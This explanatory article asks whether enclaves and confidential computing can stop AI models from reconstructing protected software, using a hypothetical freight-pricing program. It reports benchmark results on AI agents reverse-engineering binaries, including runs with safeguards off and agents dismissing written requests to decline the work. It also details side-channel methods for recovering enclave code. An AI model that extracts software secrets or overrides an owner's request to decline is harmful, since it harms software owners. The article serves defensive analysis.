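# Can trusted execution and confidential computing stop an AI model from reconstructing software it is allowed to run?

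## Enclaves, protected software and what it means to reconstruct a program

Confidential computing is a way of running a program so that the people who operate the computer cannot read the program's data while it runs. Companies use it mainly on rented cloud servers, for medical records, financial data and other sensitive material. Some forms also hide the program itself, which appeals to vendors who want to sell the use of software but keep its workings secret. AI models make that secrecy harder to keep, because a model can call a program repeatedly, study the answers and write a replacement, and can also run next to the program inside the protected memory. Whether confidential computing helps in those cases depends on where the program and the model run, and on what counts as reconstructing a program.

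### Data in use

The standard account comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Data is in transit while it crosses a network, at rest while it is in storage, and in use while a processor works on it. Encryption is now routine for data in transit and at rest, but data in use is harder to protect because most computing needs it unencrypted. A readable copy therefore sits in the machine's memory, where the operating system can read it. On a cloud server, so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. Anyone who controls either program can read the data customers are processing. Data can also be exposed by accident. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, which describes the chip maker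 AMD's technology, mentions software bugs and stray crash dumps alongside malicious insiders.

The consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested "trusted execution environment". Such an environment must give some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data and cannot alter the code. The consortium lists preventing outsiders from reading the code as an optional feature.

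"Enclave" began as Intel's term for one product, but people now use it across the whole field (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*). An enclave is memory and processor state that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The host is whoever operates the machine, together with its operating system, hypervisor and administrators. The workload is the code that runs inside the enclave and sees the data unencrypted.

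### How an enclave works

In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, for example, an engine in the processor's memory controllers encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Each protected virtual machine receives its own random key when it starts, and the hardware controls the use of that key. A host that copies the virtual machine's private memory gets only ciphertext.

Encryption alone doesn't stop a hostile host from corrupting the encrypted data or replacing it with an older copy. To prevent this, the processor uses a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory. When software or a device tries to reach a page, the hardware checks the table and blocks any access that breaks the rules. The hypervisor still chooses which virtual machine runs and how much memory each one gets. Garcia-Tobin and Knight's *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* describes the same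 division of control in the equivalent design from Arm, another chip designer, where administrators can still manage a workload but can no longer read or modify it.

A program must be able to send data out to be useful, so the workload can mark some of its memory pages as shared, which lets the host read them. The hardware does not control what the workload writes to those pages. If the workload writes a secret there, the host can read it even though the enclave is working as designed.

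The remaining steps let a remote party check the enclave before trusting it. Before the virtual machine starts, the hypervisor passes its initial code and data to a small security processor on the same chip. That processor computes a cryptographic hash of them, called the enclave's measurement. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code or data. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of the measurement that the remote party can check. If the measurement matches the expected value, the remote party can send its secrets to the enclave over an encrypted connection.

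The order of these steps matters for hiding software, because the initial code comes from the host and is therefore not secret. Intel's older enclaves have the same limitation. *DynSGX* (Silva, Barbosa and Brito, 2017) works around it with a tool that loads sensitive functions into a running enclave.

### What the main kinds enclose

Intel SGX encloses part of a single process. The developer picks the code and data that go inside, and the operating system stays outside. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, operating system included. Existing programs can run inside without changes, but far more software inside the boundary has to be trustworthy.

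AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes a different approach, used by Amazon's cloud division. A customer creates a separate virtual machine from part of a server it already rents, called the parent instance. The new machine has no permanent storage or outside network access, only a local connection to its parent.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, have a confidential mode that extends a virtual machine's enclave beyond the main processor, so a large model can itself run inside an enclave. On the Blackwell generation, the protection covers GPU memory, the link between processor and GPU, and the links among GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The model's weights, the prompts it receives and the text it generates all stay inside the enclave. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform extends the enclave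 to a full rack of 72 GPUs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) puts the loss of speed on the earlier Hopper generation at no more than 7 per cent.

### A freight-pricing program

A hypothetical freight company has a pricing program of 16,000 lines. A customer enters the start and end of a journey, the weight of the shipment and, if it has one, a customer code, and the program returns a price and a route. The program is about the size of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit that AI models have to rebuild in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. It is a little smaller than the programs in DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, which average 16,900 lines and test how well AI models reverse-engineer compiled software.

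The program looks up prices in a tariff table of 160 figures, covering 8 destination zones and 20 weight bands. It chooses the route using a method that the company developed and regards as a trade secret. It also grants a discount, but only to a caller who enters one particular 40-bit customer code out of 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values.

The company is the owner, the party whose software is meant to stay secret. The program is protected software, which the owner lets others run but not read or copy.

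### Three meanings of "reconstruct"

Software firms usually ship a binary, the compiled form that a processor executes, and keep the source code that their programmers wrote. Source recovery means obtaining that source code, or an equivalent of it, from the program's code. A binary often lacks the original names and comments, so the result tends to be a working equivalent rather than the same file. Anyone who has it can read the freight company's routing method step by step. Source recovery requires access to the binary or the source.

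A behavioural clone, which is a newly written program that gives the same outputs as the original, needs neither. Its author can work from black-box access, which means being able only to choose inputs and see outputs. The clone may produce those outputs quite differently. For example, a clone of the freight program might arrive at the same routes by a method that the owner has never thought of.

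People were making such clones long before AI models could. World Programming, a rival of the software company SAS Institute, reproduced the functions of SAS's program by observing and testing it. Courthouse News reported that World Programming had no access to the source code and did not decompile the program (translate its compiled form back into readable code). The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) that copyright does not protect what a program does, only the form in which its author expressed it. Many technical defences likewise protect a program's code but leave its behaviour open to copying.

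The narrowest aim is to extract one valuable secret, such as a constant, a table or a key. A competitor that wants to undercut the freight company has little use for the 16,000 lines of code if it can get the 160 prices, and a dishonest customer wants only the discount code.

A defence can stop one of these and do nothing about another. Suppose the owner puts the freight program on a server that returns quotes and reveals nothing else. Callers can't recover the source because they have no code to study. But a caller who knows the zones and weight bands can still get the whole tariff table by requesting a quote for each of the 160 combinations. Limiting each caller to 200 quotes wouldn't prevent that, though the customer code would be safe for practical purposes, since 200 guesses have about one chance in 5.5 billion of finding it. The routing method is somewhere between the two, and how well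 it is protected depends on how much each route reveals.

If a model has read the program and the owner controls only how much the model may send out, a 100-byte limit stops it from sending out the program's 16,000 lines. It can still send out the customer code, which is five bytes long.

A clone can be good without containing every secret. It may give the right answer to every ordinary request but lack the discount, and a tester will discover the omission only by happening to enter the right code.

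### Four arrangements of model and software

What a model can learn depends first on where it runs relative to the software. Four arrangements cover the main possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Outside caller | The owner, or a cloud company from which the owner rents | The inputs it sends and the outputs it gets back |
| Shared enclave | Usually a cloud company | The full text of the software |
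| Separate enclaves | Usually a cloud company | The inputs it sends and the outputs it gets back |
| Customer-held machine | The model's user | Inputs and outputs, plus whatever the user can observe from outside the enclave |

The outside caller is the simplest case. The freight company runs a quoting service in an enclave rented from a cloud provider, and a customer's AI agent sends in shipment details and reads the quotes. The enclave keeps the cloud provider from reading the program. The model has the same access as any customer of an online service.

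In a shared enclave, the model and the software sit in the same isolated memory, and the model can read the software. Owners have a good commercial reason to agree to this, which economists call Arrow's information paradox. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after inspecting it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents inside an enclave judge an invention on the buyer's behalf without automatically revealing it to the buyer. Schlegel and Sun analyze the game theory of a related idea, in which a party commits in advance to forgetting what it has seen if no sale follows, and an enclave enforces the deletion. A firm thinking of buying the freight program could send in a model to read the routing method and report whether it is worth the asking price. That model is part of the workload, so it runs inside the enclave's boundary and can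 read the program's text.

When the model and the software run in separate enclaves, each has its own isolated memory, and the model can only call the software. It learns what an outside caller would learn. But because the model is also in an enclave, the owner can ask for an attestation of what was loaded there with it. On Amazon's system, the calls must go through an intermediary, since AWS allows an enclave to communicate with its parent instance but not with other enclaves.

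In a reversal of the usual cloud arrangement, the freight company delivers its program to an enclave on the customer's own server, and the customer's model runs on the same premises. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition covers this case, since it extends to on-premises servers and user devices and lists the machine's owner and anyone else with physical access among the parties to keep out. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes the same protection for work on machines that belong to third parties. With Intel's enclaves, the machine would now be a server. According to Michaud and colleagues, Intel announced in 2022 that it was withdrawing SGX from its personal processors and keeping it on its Xeon server chips, and TDX is also a Xeon technology.

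A customer who holds the machine can give the model more than a program's inputs and outputs. The customer runs the operating system and the hypervisor, so they can look for side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or memory-access patterns, that reveal what a program is doing. They can also open the case. The consortium expects enclaves to withstand simpler physical attacks, such as plugging a hostile device into a port, but it treats long, invasive attacks on the chip itself as out of scope.

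## Protecting a secret from the host and protecting it from the workload

Confidential computing mainly defends against whoever controls the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the goal is to make it economically or logically unviable for a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" to access the data and code in a running enclave, where a "pwner" is an intruder who has taken over the machine. The consortium doesn't promise absolute security, and it accepts that cost may not deter a state or an academic laboratory.

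### The consortium's threat model

The table below draws on the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis and its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a guide for companies adopting the technology.

| Kind of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Attacks through the host's firmware, hypervisor, operating system or other workloads | Flaws in the protected workload itself, including its own operating system |
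| Physical | Extracting data from chilled memory chips, monitoring the memory bus, plugging in hostile devices | Scraping the chip open, probing it with an electron microscope |
| Supply chain | Crude changes, such as an added debugging port | Tampering while the manufacturer makes the processor or installs its keys |
| Protocols and cryptography | Attacks on attestation, on the delivery of code and data, and on the ciphers | |
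| Availability | | Slowing the enclave down or stopping it |

Vendors differ on some points, such as how far they protect against a host that replays old data. Their guarantees assume that the host has no usable side channel, which is a large assumption when the secret is code. Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues compared the designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM in *Confidential Computing* and found that all four vendors leave architectural side channels out of scope.

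According to the 2026 guide, confidential computing deals with threats from outside the workload and doesn't protect against vulnerabilities within its boundary. This exclusion matters most for a model that runs inside an enclave. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It sorts the adversaries of an AI agent system into four classes: outsiders who send malicious inputs, other tenants of the same cloud, infrastructure operators, and agents that are themselves compromised or malicious. Confidential computing directly counters the operators, gives some protection against other tenants, and offers much less against a malicious agent. Other parties can verify which code the agent is running and exchange authenticated messages with it, but neither measure ensures that the agent behaves honestly.

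The consortium's writing on AI agents treats the agent as what needs protection. In *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2026) worries about administrators who steal an agent's private key, change its instructions or read its data, and recommends enclaves to prevent this. Protecting an agent from administrators is a different problem from stopping the agent from copying the software beside it.

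### Why isolation alone doesn't restrain the model

The argument against relying on an enclave to restrain a model has four premises:

1. An enclave withholds its contents from everything outside it.
2. Code inside the enclave must see those contents unencrypted to compute with them.
3. A model inside the enclave is such code.
4. A permitted caller outside the enclave receives the outputs by design.

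The enclave alone therefore doesn't hide anything that the model receives as part of its task. A model assessing the freight company's routing method receives that method, while one booking shipments receives quotes.

An enclave may not keep all of its contents secret. Secrecy of code is only an optional feature, the host usually supplies the initial code, and side channels may reveal some of the rest. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sharing is caring* that current hardware provides only half of confidentiality, because the owner of a secret still has to trust all the code that can use the enclave's shared memory and other outward channels. These limitations all mean that more information can get out, so none of them helps the enclave restrain a model.

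In practice, almost all computation needs unencrypted data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why neural networks need it. Running one means multiplying inputs by weights, and the processor needs the actual values of both. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards agency, likewise notes that software has to decrypt a protected model before using it.

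Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is the main exception. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of this and related cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude. A freight quote that normally takes 10 milliseconds would then take between 1 and 100 seconds, which is perhaps tolerable for a small program. The same overhead would make a large language model far too slow for conversation. According to the consortium's 2022 comparison, homomorphic encryption also typically hides the data but not the code, and whoever holds the key still gets the decrypted answer.

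The premise about the model is the easiest to challenge. A language model computes only on what the software around it supplies, so if that software passes on only quotes, the model can't see the freight program's text, even in the same enclave. An agent, however, can often run commands and open files. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that all code in a confidential virtual machine runs at the same privilege level by default, so a compromised agent can reach the components next to it. The premise is therefore true unless someone builds a barrier inside the enclave. It is also true, even with a barrier, whenever the task requires reading the software, as a valuation does.

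Encryption can hide a price quote from the cloud provider as it leaves the enclave, but the caller, the customer who asked for the quote, must be able to read it. The freight company can round its prices, refuse odd requests or cap the number of requests, but it has to write those rules into its own software because memory isolation doesn't provide them.

The 2026 guide describes a "clean room" in which competitors pool their data for joint analysis with cryptographic assurance that none of it can get out. That assurance depends on the parties agreeing in advance on the exact application that will handle the data, removing interactive logins and restricting what the application logs. If the approved application writes a competitor's records into its results, the hardware won't stop it. The parties therefore have to choose code that doesn't leak, and a model that is allowed to write anything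 is a poor candidate.

### Separate enclaves

The simplest way to keep the model from reading the software is to run each in its own enclave, which leaves the model with only black-box access.

This slows communication somewhat. Messages between two confidential virtual machines normally pass through memory that the host can read, so each side must encrypt what it sends and copy it out. Al Sadi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which copying and encryption together took up to half of the processor's cycles. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds for a confidential virtual machine, which is inconvenient for services that create agents on demand. Neither delay matters much to a freight company that serves one long-running pricing program.

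Separation can't make the program's answers less informative, so the model can still request all 160 prices in the tariff table. Separation also rules out the valuation task, because a model that can only call the program can compare routes but can't judge how original the program's routing method is.

### Privilege levels within one enclave

A second barrier divides a single confidential virtual machine. AMD's processors offer virtual machine privilege levels, which let trusted software at a higher level control which memory pages code at a lower level may use. Omega, a system built by Bodea and colleagues, uses three of these levels. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level. The next level holds the software that starts agents, checks their requests against a policy and manages storage and GPUs. The agents and the language-model service run at the lowest level, where the agents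 can request text from the model but can't read its weights.

The freight company could use this design by putting its program at a higher level than the customer's model. The model would send shipment details through a controlled interface and get a quote back. It would have black-box access, as with separate enclaves, but communication would be faster because the messages never leave protected memory.

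The barrier depends on the monitor at the top, which everyone involved must trust. A flaw in the monitor could give the model the full text of the software, whereas the processor's own protections would still separate the two if they ran in separate enclaves. The number of levels is also small, so several components often have to share one. In Omega, all the agents run at the same level and need additional sandboxes to separate them. Bodea and colleagues also exclude side-channel and physical attacks from their threat model.

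### Code that can run but not be read

A third proposal is to mark the software's memory as execute-only. The processor can fetch and run instructions from this memory, but any attempt to read them as data fails. Makers of microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and industrial equipment, offer this feature so one company can add its code to a chip and then hand the chip to another company for further development.

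Schink and Obermaier (2019), in *Taking a Look into Execute-Only Memory*, showed that the second company can often work out the code anyway. Their attack has three steps:

1. Set the processor's registers and working memory to known values.
2. Run a single hidden instruction, using either the debugger or a timed interrupt to stop straight afterwards.
3. Read the registers and memory again and see what changed.

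In one example from Schink and Obermaier, a register goes from 35 to 66 and the program counter advances by two bytes. The instruction must therefore be 16 bits long, and it can't be a branch, because a branch never changes that register. It might add 31, or load or copy the value 66. Running it again with other starting values narrows the possibilities. Schink and Obermaier automated the process and recovered protected firmware from devices by different manufacturers. Some chips prevent a debugger from stopping inside protected code, but a timed interrupt still worked on them. A few instructions, such as memory barriers, have no visible effect and are harder to identify.

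The attack works because execute-only memory hides the stored instructions but not the registers and working memory, which the hidden code shares with other code. An enclave isolates all three. Execute-only memory is meant to give outsiders only black-box access, but someone who can interrupt the program can see the effect of every instruction, which reveals far more than the final outputs.

A model running as an ordinary process, with no power to interrupt other programs or inspect their registers, couldn't carry out this attack. In that case, though, most of the protection comes from the operating system's separation of processes. Execute-only memory is also awkward for secrets that are data. The tariff table is a list of numbers that the pricing program must read, and Texas Instruments advises against allowing such reads on one of its product series when the aim is to protect intellectual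 property.

### When the model's user controls the machine

In the cases so far, the host and the model are different parties. They become the same party if a customer holds the server and gives its AI agent administrator rights over it. The agent then acts for the host, which is the adversary that confidential computing is designed to defend against.

Without an enclave, an agent that controls the host could copy the binary from memory or disk and decompile it. An enclave lets the freight company ship the program encrypted and release the key only after attestation shows that a genuine enclave will receive it. Even if the agent replaces the operating system or the hypervisor, it will find only ciphertext in the enclave's private memory.

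An agent with administrator rights on the host is still outside the boundary, but an agent with administrator rights inside the confidential virtual machine is part of the workload and can access everything there. The consortium's 2026 guide recommends removing interactive logins such as SSH, which conventional virtual machines include, at the highest of its three levels of adoption. The freight company must also withhold its key from any enclave running in debug mode, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor such an enclave.

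The agent can still run the program with these protections in place. The customer has paid for quotes, so the agent may enter shipments and read the answers. As host, it also decides when the enclave starts, how much processor time it gets and when it stops. Those powers are outside the consortium's threat model, and Forough and colleagues note that preventing rollback, in which a host returns an enclave to an earlier state, requires extra mechanisms. If the pricing program counts requests only in its own memory, a restart resets the count to zero.

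Physical access weakens the protection further, because the person using the agent can attach a probe to the memory bus even though the agent can't. The 2026 guide treats a data centre's physical security as part of the overall defence, and the Confidential Computing Consortium told the US standards agency that machines outside data centres may have fewer controls.

### Lampson's confinement problem

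Keeping a secret from the host and keeping a workload from passing it on are separate tasks, and computer scientists distinguished them long before enclaves existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The service might secretly send the data to its own owner. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from transmitting information to any program except its caller.

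Lampson also mentions the reverse danger, that the service may be a proprietary program that needs protection from the customer, but he sets it aside. An enclave on the customer's machine addresses that danger. A model in a shared enclave raises the one Lampson studied, with the model as the service and the freight program as the private data.

Lampson lists ways the service can leak data. It can store the data until its owner next calls it, write a file or send a message. It can also open and close files in a pattern that another program detects, or vary its load on the machine. The bill can carry information too, since the service's owner must receive a copy. Lampson estimates that a suitably restricted bill could still leak a few bits or tens of bits. The freight company's discount code is 40 bits long, so it might fit in such a bill.

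The strictest remedy is to forbid a confined program to call any other program, but this is impractical because the ban would have to include routine requests to the operating system, which can also leak. Lampson's alternative is to confine every untrusted program that the service calls and to let the customer determine everything the service puts into its bill and other outward channels. Where full enforcement is too demanding, he suggests limiting how many bits the covert channels can carry. Al Sadi and colleagues describe their system, which restricts the channels between enclaves, as a modern approach to the same problem.

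Lampson's service returns its results to the customer who supplied the data, and that customer loses nothing by seeing them. The model evaluating the freight program instead reports to a prospective buyer, from whom the owner wants to hide the routing method. The report could reveal the method even if every hidden channel were blocked, so the owner also has to limit what the report may contain.

### What a current design promises

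The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows how a current design handles both tasks when the secret is an AI model. The model's owner, the user who sends it data, and the provider of the computers distrust one another. The design can give the owner assurance that neither the user nor the provider will get the model's weights or architecture, and give the user assurance that neither the owner nor the provider will see the inputs and outputs.

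The enclave starts with a generic program that loads and runs models. This loader contains no secrets, because anyone can reverse-engineer its image. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key-management service releases the key after checking the enclave's attestation. The loader can then read the weights, and the hardware doesn't prevent it from leaking them. All parties must therefore be able to audit the loader's source code and confirm that the binary matches it, for example by compiling the source themselves and comparing the results.

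The paper covers only the period when the model is answering requests. It leaves out training, fine-tuning, insecure backups and the security of links between multiple GPUs. It calls for defences against attempts to extract the weights from a deployed model, but the risks it lists, such as faulty hardware, stolen keys, intercepted traffic and tampered builds, do not include a user learning about the model by studying its answers.

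The freight company could use the same design with its pricing program in place of the weights. The customer's model would be the user, staying outside the enclave and receiving quotes. If the model moved inside to read the program, the parties would have to audit it as well as the loader. A loader can be small and may seldom change, but an agent may write new code while it works, as Al Sadi and colleagues point out, so the code that handles the secret may not yet exist when the parties do their audit.

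## Whether an enclave can keep a program's code unread

Someone who can read the freight company's program no longer needs its quoting service, because the file contains the 160 prices and the steps of the routing method. Limiting the number of quotes doesn't help, because the reader can run a copy on their own computer as many times as they like. The 40-bit customer code is at risk even if the company stores only a hash of it, because a reader could hash every possible code and look for a match. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 18 minutes.

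Vendors who ship only a binary have relied on how much work it takes to understand one. AI models have greatly reduced that work.

### How well models read binaries

The best evidence comes from SRE-Bench, whose design *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes in detail. Its 19 programs are private because, DAPLab explains, a model that has read a program's source can recognize the program instead of analyzing it. Experts wrote the programs from scratch and built 262 binaries from them, using different compiler settings and protections. An AI agent receives a binary and standard tools, including Ghidra, a decompiler whose output resembles the programming language C. Each binary comes with six tasks, and the agent must complete all six to solve it.

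The tasks test whether the agent understands the program, not whether it can reproduce the source file. Some of the programs compress files into a private format, and the agent has to write a tool that restores the files exactly, although the binary contains no decompression code. Others are games with six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. The agent has to work out what triggers each one, which is much like finding the freight program's discount code.

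OpenAI published scores for two of its models in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the newer model. Spence and colleagues add results for two Anthropic models.

| Model | Binaries solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

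These results come from favourable conditions. The developers switched off the safeguards that make models refuse hacking tasks, set no spending limit and used the highest reasoning effort. At medium effort, Sol solved only 5.8 per cent of the binaries in one attempt. The Anthropic models also received an extra sentence explaining how the malware tasks were graded. Without that sentence, Opus 5.5 scored 76.3 per cent.

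Spence and colleagues ran a second test under conditions closer to a customer's, with safeguards on and limits of 500 steps and six hours. Astra often refused, and only 181 of its 262 runs produced a result that could be graded. It solved 149 of those, at an average of $13.50 and 18 minutes. Sol solved 80 of 254, at an average of $42.50 and 88 minutes. Astra's averages exclude the games, because none of its game runs produced a gradable result. In the test without safeguards, the games were Astra's hardest group, and it solved about 68 per cent of them in one attempt and 97 per cent within four.

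The four-attempt scores also apply only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. Astra produced both right and wrong answers for 69 of the 262 binaries, and the benchmark's private grader told them apart. A customer who can run the freight program can partly replace the grader by comparing the reconstruction's quotes with the program's.

A program's size and originality affect the cost of reconstructing it. Spence and colleagues gave Sol eight versions of each of three compression programs. Sol solved every version of a private program of about 1,100 lines for roughly $1 each, and every version of gzip, a widely used open-source compressor, with about 200 lines changed, for roughly $2 each. It solved seven of the eight versions of the full-sized private program, at about $31 per version. A freight program made mostly of open-source code would therefore give its few original parts little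 protection. The benchmark contains no programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, so it can't show how well models would handle them.

### What decompilation recovers

A decompiler can reconstruct a program's functions, loops, conditions and constants. It can't recover comments, which the compiler discards, or the original names if the owner has stripped them from the binary. It also can't recover the reasons behind the design. Decompiled routing code might show that the program counts certain roads as 12 per cent longer than they are, but not why the company chose 12 per cent or what it tried before.

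A model can suggest names and explanations, but these are guesses. In tests with *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark made from 96 software projects, language models had difficulty recovering names and data types from stripped binaries, though those tests predate Astra. But a competitor can use the routing method without knowing what its programmers called the variables. Stripping the names from SRE-Bench's binaries cut the four weakest models' scores by 50 to 71 per cent but did not affect Astra's.

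Owners can also obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyze. Spence and colleagues built 44 protections, including ones that encrypt code, disguise text and detect debuggers. On comparable binaries, these cut Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 tasks out of six, and cut the score of Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's score fell by only 0.10, although each task it completed cost about 1.5 times as much. Written requests for AI agents to decline the work failed because capable models dismissed them in a single step, and in one configuration a request helped a model find the protected code.

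Some vendors sell obfuscation products that they claim defend against AI-assisted reverse engineering. SRE-Bench tests its creators' own protections, not commercial products.

Spence and colleagues accept that no protection of this kind can hold forever against an analyst who controls the machine. The processor has to execute readable instructions, and the analyst can read them from memory as they run. Some of their protected programs fetch a decryption key from a licence server at each run, but the analyst can then read the key from memory too. An enclave removes this weakness by denying the analyst access to the memory.

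### Why code isn't secret by default

An enclave doesn't hide a program that the host has already seen. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, confidential computing protects the confidentiality of data and the integrity of data and code, but does not ensure the confidentiality of code.

The host loads the enclave's initial code, so it needs a readable copy of it. A customer who receives the freight program as an ordinary enclave image can decompile the file. That customer is in the same position as an agent in SRE-Bench, and the enclave doesn't make the program any harder to reconstruct.

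The remedy is to start with code that contains no secrets and bring in the real program afterwards. Intel's Protected Code Loader for SGX is a tool of this kind, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design handles model weights in a similar way. For the freight program, it would work like this:

1. The company compiles and encrypts the program, and keeps the key on its own server.
2. The host starts an enclave that contains only a small loader, which anyone may read.
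3. The processor measures the loader and signs an attestation, which also carries a fresh key for setting up an encrypted connection.
4. The company's server checks the signature, the processor's firmware version and the loader's measurement, and confirms that debug mode is off.
5. The server sends the decryption key over the encrypted connection, which ends inside the enclave.
6. The loader decrypts the program in private memory and runs it.

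The host now holds a public loader and an encrypted file, and neither reveals the routing method. The procedure depends on nobody having used a physical attack to extract the keys that sign attestations.

This approach also relies heavily on the loader. According to ANSSI, the measurement doesn't include memory pages added after startup, so the attestation covers only the loader, not the program it later loads. A flawed loader could run an attacker's code beside the decrypted program. Anything else that starts before the key arrives poses the same risk. Cloud providers usually supply some of the startup firmware on rented confidential virtual machines. As of October 2025, ANSSI found no provider that let customers audit the full startup sequence, which could allow a rogue administrator to insert code.

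### Inferring instructions from outside

Encrypted loading hides the program's code, but the host still controls interrupts and the tables that map memory. *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the code an attacker can learn through that control. The attacker in the study runs the operating system or the hypervisor and can read the loader, but can't choose when the secret program runs or what secret inputs it receives.

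As in Schink and Obermaier's work on execute-only memory, the attacker interrupts the program after every instruction. But an enclave hides the registers and the contents of memory, so the attacker can see only roughly how long the instruction took, whether it read or wrote memory, whether it used the stack (a program's temporary working area) and whether it jumped to another part of the program. The attacker then lists every instruction that could have left the same traces. Puddu and colleagues call this list the candidate set. If it has only one member, the attacker has identified the instruction.

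The lists of candidates are long for native code, the compiled form that a processor runs directly. In a small test loop on an Intel processor, a multiplication had 581 candidates, a read from the stack had 545 and a jump had 23. About 80 per cent of the instructions on Intel and AMD processors fall into sets of more than 100.

Puddu and colleagues also considered an unrealistically strong attacker who knows exactly how long each instruction takes and which parts of the processor it uses. Even that attacker could identify at most about 10 per cent of the instruction set with certainty, and could narrow about half of it only to sets of ten or more possible instructions. They conclude that native code largely resists such attacks.

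That conclusion rests mainly on a published catalogue of how individual instructions behave, not on attempts to reconstruct real programs. It also treats each instruction separately. Compilers tend to produce common sequences, so a model trained on a lot of compiled code might narrow down the candidates for an instruction from the neighbouring ones. Puddu and colleagues didn't test this, and native code may be less safe than their counts suggest.

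### Code that runs through an interpreter

Some confidential computing products accept programs in WebAssembly, a portable format that an interpreter inside the enclave translates as it runs. This leaks much more about the program than running native code does. A multiplication that takes one native instruction takes nine in the interpreter that Puddu and colleagues studied, so the attacker gets a longer and more distinctive trace. The attacker also has fewer possible instructions to choose from, because WebAssembly has 172 core instructions, while the processors' own instruction sets are roughly 6 to 14 times larger.

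In the WebAssembly version of the test loop, the attacker could identify 17 of the 20 instructions exactly. Puddu and colleagues then attacked three larger programs in an SGX enclave: a set of cryptographic functions, part of a chess engine and a program that computes hashes. They recovered 46 to 50 per cent of the instructions with certainty while the interpreter was loading the programs, and about 28 per cent while it was executing them. Each figure comes from a single run. The 2024 version of *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* extends the attack to a second interpreter.

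Loading is the more revealing stage for an owner whose secrets are in rarely used code, because the interpreter reads the whole program as it loads, including code that may never run. The freight program's discount check would leave a trace even if no caller ever entered the right customer code.

Still, the attack reveals the program's operations but not the constants they use. The attacker might learn that the program compares the caller's code with a stored value without learning the value. The 160 prices would stay hidden for the same reason. The routing method is more exposed because much of it consists of the order of operations.

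### Confidential virtual machines

Puddu and colleagues demonstrated their attack on SGX and expected it to work on AMD's technology too. Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025), in *Lost in the Pages*, confirmed this for SEV-SNP virtual machines. They first ran known code on an identical system and recorded the pattern that each WebAssembly instruction produced. They then interrupted the victim after every native instruction, removed its access to memory and recorded which pages it tried to access next. Two pages were especially useful. One held the interpreter's stack, and the other held the table that the interpreter reads before each WebAssembly instruction, so accesses to that table showed where one instruction ended and the next began.

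Berthilsson and Gehrmann chose the best match from their records for each stretch of the trace. They correctly recovered 67 to 78 per cent of the executed instructions in seven test programs, which encrypted data, played chess or calculated prime numbers.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 28 per cent. Puddu and colleagues counted only instructions they could identify with certainty, while Berthilsson and Gehrmann counted best guesses that turned out to be right. A real attacker wouldn't know which guesses were wrong. Berthilsson and Gehrmann's figure also counts an instruction again each time it runs, so a few loops that run many times can dominate the total, and the share of the program's text recovered may differ from 70 per cent.

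The attack also slows the program down. In one measurement, 22 milliseconds of work took almost 39 seconds, about 1,740 times as long. A freight quote that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take about 17 seconds, which a company monitoring its own service would notice. But when Berthilsson and Gehrmann ignored the timing measurements and relied on memory accesses, their accuracy fell by only 8 to 15 per cent. They suggest that an attacker with a probe on the memory bus might record enough memory accesses without slowing the program.

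### Defences against instruction leakage

The simplest defence is to compile the program to native code before encrypting it. This removes the interpreter and the patterns it creates, but the owner loses WebAssembly's portability and built-in sandbox. An owner who needs an interpreter can randomize it, for example by shuffling its layout or giving each instruction several equivalent implementations. The attacker's recordings from a standard copy would then no longer match the randomized one. Berthilsson and Gehrmann warn that the extra implementations are harder to maintain and may create new differences for an attacker to measure.

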